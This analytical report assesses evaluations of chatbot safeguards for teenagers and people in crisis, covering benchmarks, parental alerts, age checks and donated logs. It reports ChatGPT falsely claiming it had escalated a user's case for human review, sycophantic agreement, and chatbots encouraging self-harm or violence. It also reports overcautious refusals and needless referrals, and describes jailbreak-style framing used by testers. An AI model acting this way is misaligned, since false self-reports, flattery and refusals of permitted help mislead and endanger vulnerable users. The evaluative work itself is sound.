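When the teenager pushed back without the added prompt, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental health conditions and 9.7 on medication advice. The prompt reduced the increase to 4.0 points on substance misuse, but only to 9.9 on diagnosis.

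Overall, the added prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. These are the results for some current models, with the overall rates worked out from the published counts:

| Model and reasoning effort | No added prompt | Prompt for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta), extra high | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 31.5% | 13.9% |
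| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta), minimal | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 61.4% | 31.4% |

In these rates, a chatbot fails a criterion in a situation if it fails in any of about nine versions of that situation, so they are not the share of conversations that went wrong. In the conversations where the researchers compared accepting help with declining it, about 20% to 24% of individual ratings were failures without the prompt. The headline figure of 43.3% is roughly twice as high, probably in large part because of this way of counting.

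Some of the improvement is also smaller than it looks. On emotional dependence, the prompt reduced failures from 54% to 15%, but most of the shift was to replies that met only part of the standard. Full passes rose from about 4% to 18%. Chatbots' rate of failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and their rate of failing to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. For recent self-harm, the rule requires the chatbot to ask about injuries and suicidal intent, so a kind reply that doesn't ask fails.

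The large differences between models are probably real, but the order of models with similar scores may not be. On the 58 ratings where both the grader and most clinicians thought a criterion applied, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.66. The customary minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The three clinicians who rated each conversation agreed with one another even less.

The test is relevant to Google's claim that protections for minors stop Gemini from acting as a companion. Gemini 4 Argon failed 65.7% of the criteria on relationships and the chatbot's identity without the prompt, and 14.0% with it. So Google can't rely on the model's ordinary behaviour for this protection, and much depends on what the Gemini app adds for teenage accounts. The researchers did not test the app.

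### Recognising distress without offering help

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people in crisis to hotlines. In October 2026, the data and evaluation company Scale AI published DistressBench, a test of whether models give referrals. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that in about 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but did not refer them to a resource such as a hotline. The headline is wrong because the 35% is a share of conversations, not chatbots. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) had described the same pattern four days earlier.

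The features an app adds around the model could matter more here than in any other test. Claude.ai's separate banner can still show a hotline when the model's reply omits it, whereas ChatGPT's referral is supposed to be in the reply itself. If Scale AI tested the models through the API, a missing referral is stronger evidence against OpenAI's safeguard than against Anthropic's. Transluce reports that, apart from such banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API.

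A test's result can also depend on whether it counts earlier referrals. Mock and colleagues say DistressBench has 718 items and does not score the full conversation. If a chatbot gave a hotline number in its second reply but not in its sixth, a test that graded only the sixth might record a failure. Some clinicians would agree that this is a failure, while others would find repeating the number annoying.

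Mock and colleagues also found a possible reason why recognising distress isn't enough. Nine of the chatbots they tested save the reasoning they produce before replying, and the researchers had another model read it. When the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for every step the rule required, 58% failed. When it included a complete plan, 14% failed. Chatbots that chose to skip a step nearly always gave the teenager's refusal as the reason. Saved reasoning may leave out some of what influenced a reply, and the cases where a chatbot made a complete plan may have been easier. Still, the difference between 58% and 14% suggests that developers should train models on what to do about a risk as well as how to spot it.

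Axios reported that in Transluce's tests, newer models increasingly combined help and harm in one reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support but also write the suicide-related story or farewell note they had asked for. A test that only checks for a hotline number would pass that reply, but CCDH's rule would probably fail it.

### Company figures beside outside figures

Companies and outside testers have seldom published results for the same version of a model. These are the closest pairs:

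| Company's figure | Nearest outside figure | Why they are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 Instant's failures on delusions and mania fell from 72.7% to 7.4% | Transluce: 69% to 82% for three older models or families, about 2% to 36% for the newest | Different models; OpenAI graded one reply and Transluce graded conversations |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466 on delusions and mania | Weilnhammer and colleagues: GPT-5 averaged 3.02 out of 10, second best of nine | Probably the same model, but one figure is a pass rate and the other a severity score |
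| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm for users under 18 | Mock and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna failed 18.1% of criteria on acute harm, with the prompt for teenagers | Related models; the outside test covers more subjects and counts the worst of several versions |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm | Mock and colleagues: Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26.5% of criteria on acute harm, or 10.5% with the prompt | Later model; the simulated users are teenagers, whom Anthropic does not allow on Claude.ai |

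The first pair of results supports OpenAI's account of the direction and rough size of the change. In the second pair, GPT-5 Thinking failed more than half of OpenAI's own test but ranked second in an outside audit. These results are compatible because OpenAI built its test from conversations that its models had handled badly, and most of the other chatbots in the audit did worse than GPT-5 Thinking.

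Different ways of counting could account for much of the gap in the third pair, between OpenAI's failure rate of 1.3% and the outsiders' 18.1%. If a chatbot fails 1.3% of the time in each of nine versions of a situation, and the failures are independent, it will fail in at least one version about 11% of the time (1 − 0.987^9). The remaining difference is small enough to come from the model, the wider range of subjects or the rule that a chatbot must ask about danger. The outside result is a reason to ask OpenAI how often its model fails to ask about danger, but not to call the company's figure false.

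To find out what causes a difference between two results, testers have to change one thing at a time. Some of these studies did so, and the effects were large:

| What the testers changed | What they kept the same | Effect on failures |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, by rewriting attacks that failed | Model and grading rule | 53% to 91% for MiniMax M2.5 (Lee and colleagues) |
| The system prompt, one part of the product layer | Models, situations and rule | 43.3% to 24.9% (Mock and colleagues) |
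| Reasoning effort | Model, situations and rule | 40.1% to 28.9% for Muse Spark 1.3 without the added prompt |
| The model | Situations and rule | From 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, without the added prompt |

The grading rule can affect the results just as much. Mock and colleagues report that, with the prompt for teenagers, 15% of ratings on emotional dependence were failures. Counting partial passes as failures would raise the figure to 82% for the same conversations.

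Testers often overlook reasoning effort. Mock and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at its maximum setting, which probably helped it rank first in the test without the added prompt. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at the lowest settings, to match ordinary use. A teenager with a free account may therefore get worse replies than those behind the 14.0% figure. Differences between the app and the API could also affect the replies.

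### What changed between model generations

Models have improved most clearly in the most obvious cases. Leading models now rarely encourage suicide outright, and they reinforce delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. Different groups found similar improvements using different simulated users and graders, so the result is unlikely to be due to one method. Transluce could test the oldest models only through the API, because the companies had already removed them from their apps, so its results don't show how much safer the apps have become.

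Safeguards have not improved at every company or for every kind of risk. Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3 in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues. On the tests with simulated teenagers, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon all failed 61% to 62% of the criteria without the added prompt. With it, their failure rates fell to 44%, 35% and 31%, respectively. The newer Gemini models seem to follow safety instructions better without being safer by default, although the three also differ in size and reasoning effort. Models of every generation still have trouble with hints, and with dangerous requests that look like ordinary tasks, such as help with writing.

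Refusing more often would not solve these problems, because a chatbot can refuse a request and then treat the person badly in the rest of the conversation. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate of the eight models, 86%, but attacks on it succeeded 97% of the time.

Refusals and excessive caution can also harm people who ask for help. In the RAND study, ChatGPT tended not to give direct answers even to low-risk questions about where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good online resources. Gemini tended not to answer directly at any level of risk. In one study covered by the June 2026 review, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran whose case it assessed, including the least urgent cases. Someone who is told to go to hospital unnecessarily may be less willing to describe their feelings next time.

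It is hard to tell whether newer models have this fault, because many recent testers did not look for it. None of the 22 criteria used by Mock and colleagues penalises a chatbot for refusing a harmless request. Their clinicians also struggled to agree on how far a chatbot should probe for danger before it raises worries the teenager didn't have.

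## Testing parental alerts, crisis notices, age checks and reporting forms

Parental alerts are harder to test than a chatbot's replies, which a tester can grade as soon as they appear. An alert may reach another person's inbox hours later, or never. If none arrives, the company may not offer alerts for that kind of account, the conversation may not have met the threshold for one, or the email may be in a spam folder. Testers therefore have to set up accounts that qualify for alerts and create the condition that should trigger one. They then record whether an alert arrives, how long it takes and who receives it, and try to get around the feature as a teenager might.

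Testers also need conversations that should not trigger the feature. A test made up only of crises would not reveal that alerts also went out for every history essay mentioning suicide. Parents who received so many false alerts would soon stop reading them.

### Checking a list of promises one feature at a time

The best model for this work comes from social media. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) compared Instagram's protections for teenagers with Meta's announcements. Arturo Béjar, who used to run child safety engineering at Facebook, first tested the protections in March 2025. He repeated the tests in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University.

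One test of Instagram's safeguards for teenagers started from a Meta web page with 53 entries. The testers dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not test without uploading harmful content. For each of the other 47 they wrote a question, such as whether a teenager who spends a long time on Instagram gets a reminder to take a break. They then created accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents and for strangers trying to contact a teenager. They left the teenage accounts on default settings, tested them immediately and again after two weeks, and recorded the screen throughout.

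| Rating | Rule | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Meta has removed it, or a user can get around it by accident or in under three minutes | 30 |
| Yellow | It works as described, but only reduces harm, does nothing for the wider community, or is off by default | 9 |
| Green | It works as described, prevents harm, helps the wider community and is on by default | 8 |

Fairplay and its partners wrote that only eight features worked as advertised with no limitations. By their own criteria, the nine features rated yellow also worked as described, so 17 features, or 36%, did what Meta said. A tool could lose its green rating for being optional even if Meta had advertised it as optional. The colour ratings are a reasonable guide for parents, but anyone arguing that Meta misled the public needs to compare each feature's result with the exact wording of Meta's promise.

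Researchers tested Instagram's Hidden Words tool by sending an abusive message from one teenage account to another, and Instagram did not filter it. Meta replied that the tool was only meant to filter message requests, according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Meta seems to be right that the tool was not meant to filter this message, since the promise quoted in the researchers' audit covers comments and message requests. But the researchers also posted an offensive comment, and Instagram did not hide that either.

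Meta called the audit "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. That could be true even if most of the individual tools are weak, because the audit did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. Fairplay and the other campaign groups behind the report want stricter laws, which is a reason to check the recordings rather than rely on the report's wording. Cybersecurity for Democracy, which ran the summer tests with Béjar, has a policy of not endorsing legislation. The findings also go out of date. In March an adult account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, but Meta appears to have fixed this before the summer.

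A larger audit in 2026 found that 51 of 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were broken, buried or missing, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports that the researchers asked whether each feature worked as described and whether children could realistically find and use it. The companies largely disputed the findings. Asking these questions separately is more useful than giving each feature a single colour rating, because a company fixes a hidden setting and a broken one in different ways.

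Neither audit could measure how many teenagers use a feature, so a tool that passed every test could still protect almost nobody. Meta once publicised that more than 90% of teenagers who set certain reminders kept them on. In court testimony reported by SBS, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted that Meta had not disclosed that only 1% or 2% of accounts had set them. He said Meta later turned the features on by default.

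### Whether ChatGPT alerts parents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's parental controls on September 29, 2025, with notifications for linked parents. In *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* (2026), Nelson reported that repeated, explicit attempts to trigger a notification had failed. BrightCanary, which sells monitoring software to parents, published her article on its site, so the article is weak evidence by itself.

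Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin ran a more systematic test, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They had people send prompts in seven risk areas from a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Prompts about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced no alerts. Prompts about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes did, with physical harm producing the most.

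OpenAI does not seem to have promised alerts for the four categories that produced none. Even after it extended its alerts to violent activity in July 2026, months after the study, the subjects it named were suicide, self-harm and violence. The inconsistent alerts on physical harm are more worrying, but they are hard to interpret because every session ran on one child account. If OpenAI considers an account's history or holds back repeat alerts, then each session affected the next. Ersoz and colleagues also point out that an alert could be missing because of a delivery problem or because a system groups emails together.

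The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assessment in which more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts, avoids some of these problems. Testers played four teenagers aged 13 to 17, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. They kept each conversation going for a set time, from under five minutes to an hour, to find when an alert would go out. OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

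The institute's ordinary testing, which ran for weeks, did produce four alerts. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. OpenAI sent two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, including 251 judged to warrant a crisis resource, and OpenAI sent two alerts, both within an hour. Parents would not want an alert for every such message, so the other 788 prompts should not be counted as missing alerts. But the two later alerts did not give the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not repeat them when the account went on discussing the same subjects.

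The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a disclosure is. OpenAI instead said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and some for less, and it stood by its interpretation.

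The published details don't establish why only some accounts produced alerts. Those accounts had longer histories than the new ones, but they had also been linked for longer and were on a paid plan, while the new accounts were free. OpenAI also didn't switch on its eating disorder alerts until September 10, more than three weeks after announcing them, so any eating disorder conversations before then could not have triggered one.

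Even so, OpenAI's explanation covers only some of the accounts. Suppose eight had been linked for long enough and the relevant alert was live. If each account had a 31% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting none from all eight would be about 5% (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). That result would therefore be unlikely if the alert usually works, but plausible if it works a quarter of the time. The institute could make its case much stronger by publishing the linking time, the date and the result for each account.

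In a better experiment, testers would link all the accounts on the same day, then use half for homework and half for sensitive conversations. After several weeks, they would make the same explicit disclosure on every account. If only the accounts used for sensitive conversations produced alerts, their history would be the likely cause.

OpenAI added a mention of the three-hour delay to its help page after reviewing the institute's draft. Until then, a parent who linked an account during a crisis had no obvious way to know that the alerts were not yet working. Faster alerts are possible, at least in smaller products. When the institute tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

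Meta's parental alerts need a test of the same kind. Common Sense Media included Meta AI when it tested four chatbots for teenage mental health support, but it examined the chatbots' replies rather than the alerts. Meta says its staff check every flagged chat, so a hundred invented crises would take reviewers' time away from real teenagers and might bring the police to a tester's home. A sensible test would use only a few invented crises and have an agreed contact at Meta who can call off an emergency response.

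### Controls that a teenager can get around

Parents can set Quiet Hours, during which ChatGPT is unavailable on a teenager's linked account. The institute's testers found no way to bypass Quiet Hours within the app, but changing the device's time zone worked. Experts told Consumer Reports that teenagers can also avoid parental controls altogether by opening a second account with another email address or by using ChatGPT without logging in.

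Testers and companies sometimes disagree about what counts as getting around a feature. OpenAI's Study Hours feature starts new chats in a tutoring mode, which a teenager can leave by deleting a short prefix from a message. The institute treated this as a failure. According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), OpenAI said the exit was deliberate because it had designed Study Hours as a flexible default after consulting teenagers and education experts. OpenAI's help page describes the feature accurately, though many parents would probably expect a mode that teenagers couldn't leave.

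In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the testers saw two break reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps starting new chats could go all evening without seeing one. OpenAI had promised only that reminders "may encourage breaks", which is almost impossible to prove false.

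### Crisis notices that appear at the wrong time

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions, in January 2026. It is supposed to show a banner for the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user describes thoughts of self-harm. The first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health appeared in *Nature Medicine* on February 23, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

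Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York found that the suicide banner appeared more reliably when users mentioned no specific method than when they described a concrete plan. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior researchers, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", as quoted in TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026). The 52% in that headline refers to medical emergencies in general, not the suicide banner's failure rate.

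An average would have hidden this fault. Suppose a banner appears in 18 of 20 conversations where the user has vague suicidal thoughts, but in only 6 of 20 where the user describes a plan. The overall rate is 60%, but the people in most danger get the banner only 30% of the time. Testers can find such patterns by changing one detail of a case and keeping the rest the same. The Mount Sinai team ran each of its medical cases in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race or gender, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026).

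In ordinary ChatGPT, the model is supposed to write hotline referrals into its replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute compared its replies to the same 201 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that every prompt warranted a crisis resource.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
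| A hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, the drop from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance. Hotline referrals fell more, most of all for depression, where the share went from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it went from 88% to 77%. A change in the underlying model could also explain these falls.

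OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings can be correct. The number of hotline notices would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them talked about a crisis, even if each conversation was less likely to show a notice. OpenAI could resolve the disagreement by publishing the share of flagged under-18 conversations that showed a hotline, before and after August 18.

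The institute also looked for unnecessary referrals. The psychiatrists had judged that none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. A teenager who sees a referral after every question about concentrating in class may not read one when they need it.

### Age estimation, and what its errors add up to

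Protections for teenagers don't help a 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult. The institute tested whether ChatGPT would recognize younger users on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts, during and after school hours, on topics such as middle-school homework, locker combinations and the start of puberty. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. It acknowledged this in its replies, but no account moved to the teenage version.

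OpenAI replied that it deliberately looks at several signals rather than simply accepting a user's stated age. It said a prediction can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The institute's test stopped halfway through that period. It showed that a child can say "I'm 13" and still use the adult version for at least a week, but not how the system would eventually have classified the child.

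OpenAI has not published error rates that would answer that question. More broadly, age checks are now common on platforms that children use but remain "largely unaudited", according to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* (2026).

An example with invented figures shows what the error rates would reveal. Take N accounts whose owners all say they are adults. Let p be the share who are really minors, m the share of those minors whom the system misses, and f the share of adults whom it wrongly treats as minors. Then

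missed minors = N × p × m

restricted adults = N × (1 − p) × f

For a million accounts, this gives:

| Minors among the accounts | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Number of minors missed | Number of adults restricted | Share of restricted users who are minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 5,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 15,000 | 9,500 | 79% |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 2,500 | 142,500 | 25% |
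| 15% | 10% | 5% | 15,000 | 42,500 | 76% |

In the top row, the system finds nine in ten minors, but about half of the people it restricts are adults. The next two rows show the effect of moving the threshold in either direction. The bottom row has the same error rates as the top row but three times as many missed minors, because more minors lied about their age.

A single accuracy figure is useless here. The system in the top row classifies 94.75% of accounts correctly, but one that called everybody an adult would score 95% without protecting any minors. An outsider should ask for both error rates, separately for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and for the share of minors in the group the company tested.

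An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly restricts can verify their age through an outside identity service, though some will not want to hand over a document. A 14-year-old whom ChatGPT mistakes for an adult has little reason to report the error.

Measuring how often ChatGPT misjudges age requires real users, because a test account lacks a real teenager's history and daily habits. Researchers would need to recruit teenagers and adults whose ages they had confirmed, with parents' consent for the minors, and ask which version of ChatGPT each had been given. The teenagers would need to have registered as adults, since the age estimate doesn't affect those who give their real age, and they may be reluctant to volunteer. If 10% of these teenagers were given the adult version, a sample of about 400 would be enough to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points.

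Outsiders would need two tests to check Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. An account registered to a 16-year-old would show whether the block exists, and accounts of real 16-year-olds who claimed to be adults would show how often the age check catches them.

### A reporting form that went almost unanswered

When other safeguards fail, a user can report a harmful reply. OpenAI's help page on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, directs EU users to a web form. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the form in September 2025 and described the result in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* (2025).

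The researchers created an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, using software that made their connection appear to come from Ireland. On September 16 they held two conversations with GPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They sometimes said a request was for a presentation, to make the chatbot more likely to answer. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful replies separately, choosing the matching category on the form for each, and then watched the account's inbox for two weeks.

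The only answer came after seven days. It did not identify the report it referred to, address the harmful reply or explain what the user could do next. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported the findings on October 30, while the European Commission was considering whether to place ChatGPT under stricter rules.

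The figure of 19 in 20 is less solid than it sounds, because all the reports came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations. OpenAI's staff may have treated them as a single case and sent a single answer. Counted that way, OpenAI did answer the only case in the test, though slowly and badly. The test also can't show whether anyone read the reports or acted on them, because a company can change its model without writing to the person who complained. It does show that a child who reported 20 dangerous replies would have learned almost nothing about what happened to the reports, which is a real failing in a reporting system however the cases are counted.

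Testers could measure how often OpenAI answers reports by filing them from many accounts in several EU countries over a few months, including some reports about harmless replies. They would log any automatic receipt, the first answer from a person and the decision, and could compare the results with the moderation data OpenAI publishes for the EU. A few weeks after each report, they could resend the same prompts several times from a new account to see whether the replies had improved.

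## Using records of real conversations

To see how a safeguard worked for a real person over weeks or months, outsiders need a record of what the person and the chatbot wrote, because tests with invented users can't show this. They can get one through the courts or from the user, a research project that collects donated logs, relatives after the user's death, or the company.

### Whose conversations outsiders get

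Users can export their own ChatGPT history and share it with anyone they trust. Those who do usually have a complaint and have recovered enough to make it. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI, needed six months before he was ready to review his logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional* (2026). An export also leaves out any conversations the user deleted and any internal warnings from the company's systems.

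Researchers can collect many such logs by asking people to donate them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained usable logs from 19 people through a survey and the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred some of these people. Another channel is the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which accepts reports from people who have seen psychological effects in themselves or others, according to Health Lab's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*.

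Transcripts collected through an appeal for harmed users can't show how common the harm is, because the appeal selects for people who were harmed. *Generative Confidants* (2026) instead analysed 75 transcripts from a diary study completed by 24 people who use AI for emotional support. Such a sample is closer to ordinary use, but people who know that a researcher will read their chats may hold back, and a group this small will probably include no rare crises.

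After a death, relatives may be the only people able to share a record. They need access to the person's device or account, and they can't always tell which passages the person meant as fiction. A log can still establish the order of events. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, recounts Rolling Stone's reporting on Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with a history of serious mental illness. On April 25, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he planned violence. Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger and delusions. Its safety filters activated only later, with replies urging him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. OpenAI told Rolling Stone that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour. OpenAI also finished releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on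 April 25, so anyone examining this log would need to know which version Taylor had.

Only a company can provide a sample drawn from all its users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint study that included an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. The paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), adds that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of these signs. Outsiders can therefore learn little from an average over all users about the people mental-health safeguards are meant to protect.

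A partner also depends on the company for access, and the two may present the results together, as OpenAI and MIT Media Lab did in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them (quoted by Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*). His warning also applies to OpenAI's later estimates of how many users are in crisis.

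### What Adler found in Allan Brooks's conversation

In October 2025, Adler published an analysis of a conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who gave him permission to study it. This was a few weeks before Adler challenged OpenAI to "prove it". The conversation was more than a million words long. Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, had spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT that May. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger.

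Adler ran classifiers over ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. OpenAI had developed the classifiers for its study with MIT and released them for anyone to use. The index entry for OpenAI's *Classifiers for "Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being in ChatGPT"* (2025) dates the last code change to March 21, 2025, so the classifiers existed weeks before Brooks needed them.

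A research tool becomes a safeguard only when the company runs it on live conversations and acts on the results. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI's classifiers could detect the problem but that the signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system. Landymore is more cautious, writing that OpenAI either was not using the classifiers or had not said that it was. Outsiders can't tell from the transcript whether the classifiers were running, because they could run without leaving a trace in it.

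The 85% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the same classifier marks 80% of replies in a harmless chat about planning a wedding, 85% is unremarkable, but if it marks 10%, OpenAI could have found Brooks easily. Running the classifiers on transcripts from ordinary users, such as those in a diary study, would provide that baseline.

ChatGPT also made false statements about its own safeguards. When Brooks realised what had happened and demanded that it report itself, it told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, and later that the session had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT couldn't request a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged the conversation. Adler knew this from four years at OpenAI, but the replies were so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added this feature, and it confirmed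 that it had not.

Outsiders should therefore not treat a chatbot's description of its own protections as evidence that they exist. The false assurance may also do harm, because a user who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

Brooks himself contacted OpenAI's support staff repeatedly and described the psychological effect on him. According to Adler, the staff sent mostly generic answers, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the company's trust and safety team. This correspondence is better evidence of how safeguards work in practice than anything ChatGPT wrote, because it records how a reporting channel handled a real report, but it is only one case. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

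OpenAI could answer much of what remains unknown by releasing, with Brooks's consent, the flags its systems raised on his conversation, their dates and any record of a human review. Brooks has already agreed to outside study of the conversation, so privacy would be a weak reason to refuse.

### Nineteen donated logs

Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, too many to read closely. They drew up 28 codes, such as whether a user expressed suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claimed to be sentient, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The team found flattery and agreement throughout the logs. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages showing them as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another, perhaps because the averages were calculated differently. Both figures are similar to Adler's result for Brooks, but they come from the same kind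 of user, so they can't serve as the missing comparison.

The researchers checked every message that the grader had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 for violence. These are the chatbots' responses:

| After the user expressed | Chatbot discouraged it or, for self-harm, referred the user to help | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated it |
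|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts | 16.7% | 33.3% |

One passage in the paper gives 17% for the encouragement of violence, probably through confusion with the figure for discouragement.

The study establishes that these failures happened to real users, which a test with invented users can't do. Its results don't mean that chatbots encourage self-harm in a tenth of such conversations, though. The researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions, so every user in the sample had already been through something serious. Several messages may also come from one person on one night. And because the team checked only messages that the grader had marked, nobody knows how many suicidal messages the grader missed.

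It also found that conversations following a message of romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, lasted more than twice as long as others. This fits OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for longer anyway.

The automated counts vary in quality. Across 560 messages, the grader's agreement with the majority of human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.57. Kappa was only 0.08, hardly better than chance, on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. ChatGPT did this when it falsely claimed to have escalated Brooks's case, so anyone counting such claims in a log will have to read the messages.

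About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, but the researchers couldn't determine the model for nine of the 19 people. They had to exclude logs that were difficult to parse, such as image files, so donors should keep the original export as well as any screenshots. OpenAI supported the study with a gift, and both OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models.

### Twenty thousand conversations on Ash

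Slingshot AI built the chatbot Ash for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash with six general-purpose models and then audited real conversations with it. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth. The paper states that the funders had no role in the analysis, which is hard to reconcile with four Slingshot employees having co-written it.

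In the comparison, the researchers sent 30 prompts from CCDH to each model 100 times. Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time. The general models did so 18% to 52% of the time according to the summary, but the lowest rate in the results table is 17.2%, for DeepSeek V3. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 20% of the time, far below the 53% CCDH had found, so these figures depend heavily on the grader, the prompts or the model version.

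Ash's rate may be low partly because it tends to avoid answering. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the general models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could be either careful judgment or indiscriminate avoidance. They tested every model through an API, so the comparison is weak evidence about the finished products.

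Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The model can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier can show a banner. For the audit, the researchers took 20,000 random conversations from users who had agreed to share data and ran an automated grader on each one four times. Clinicians read any conversation that the grader flagged and the classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
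|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs out of four needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by the grader | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
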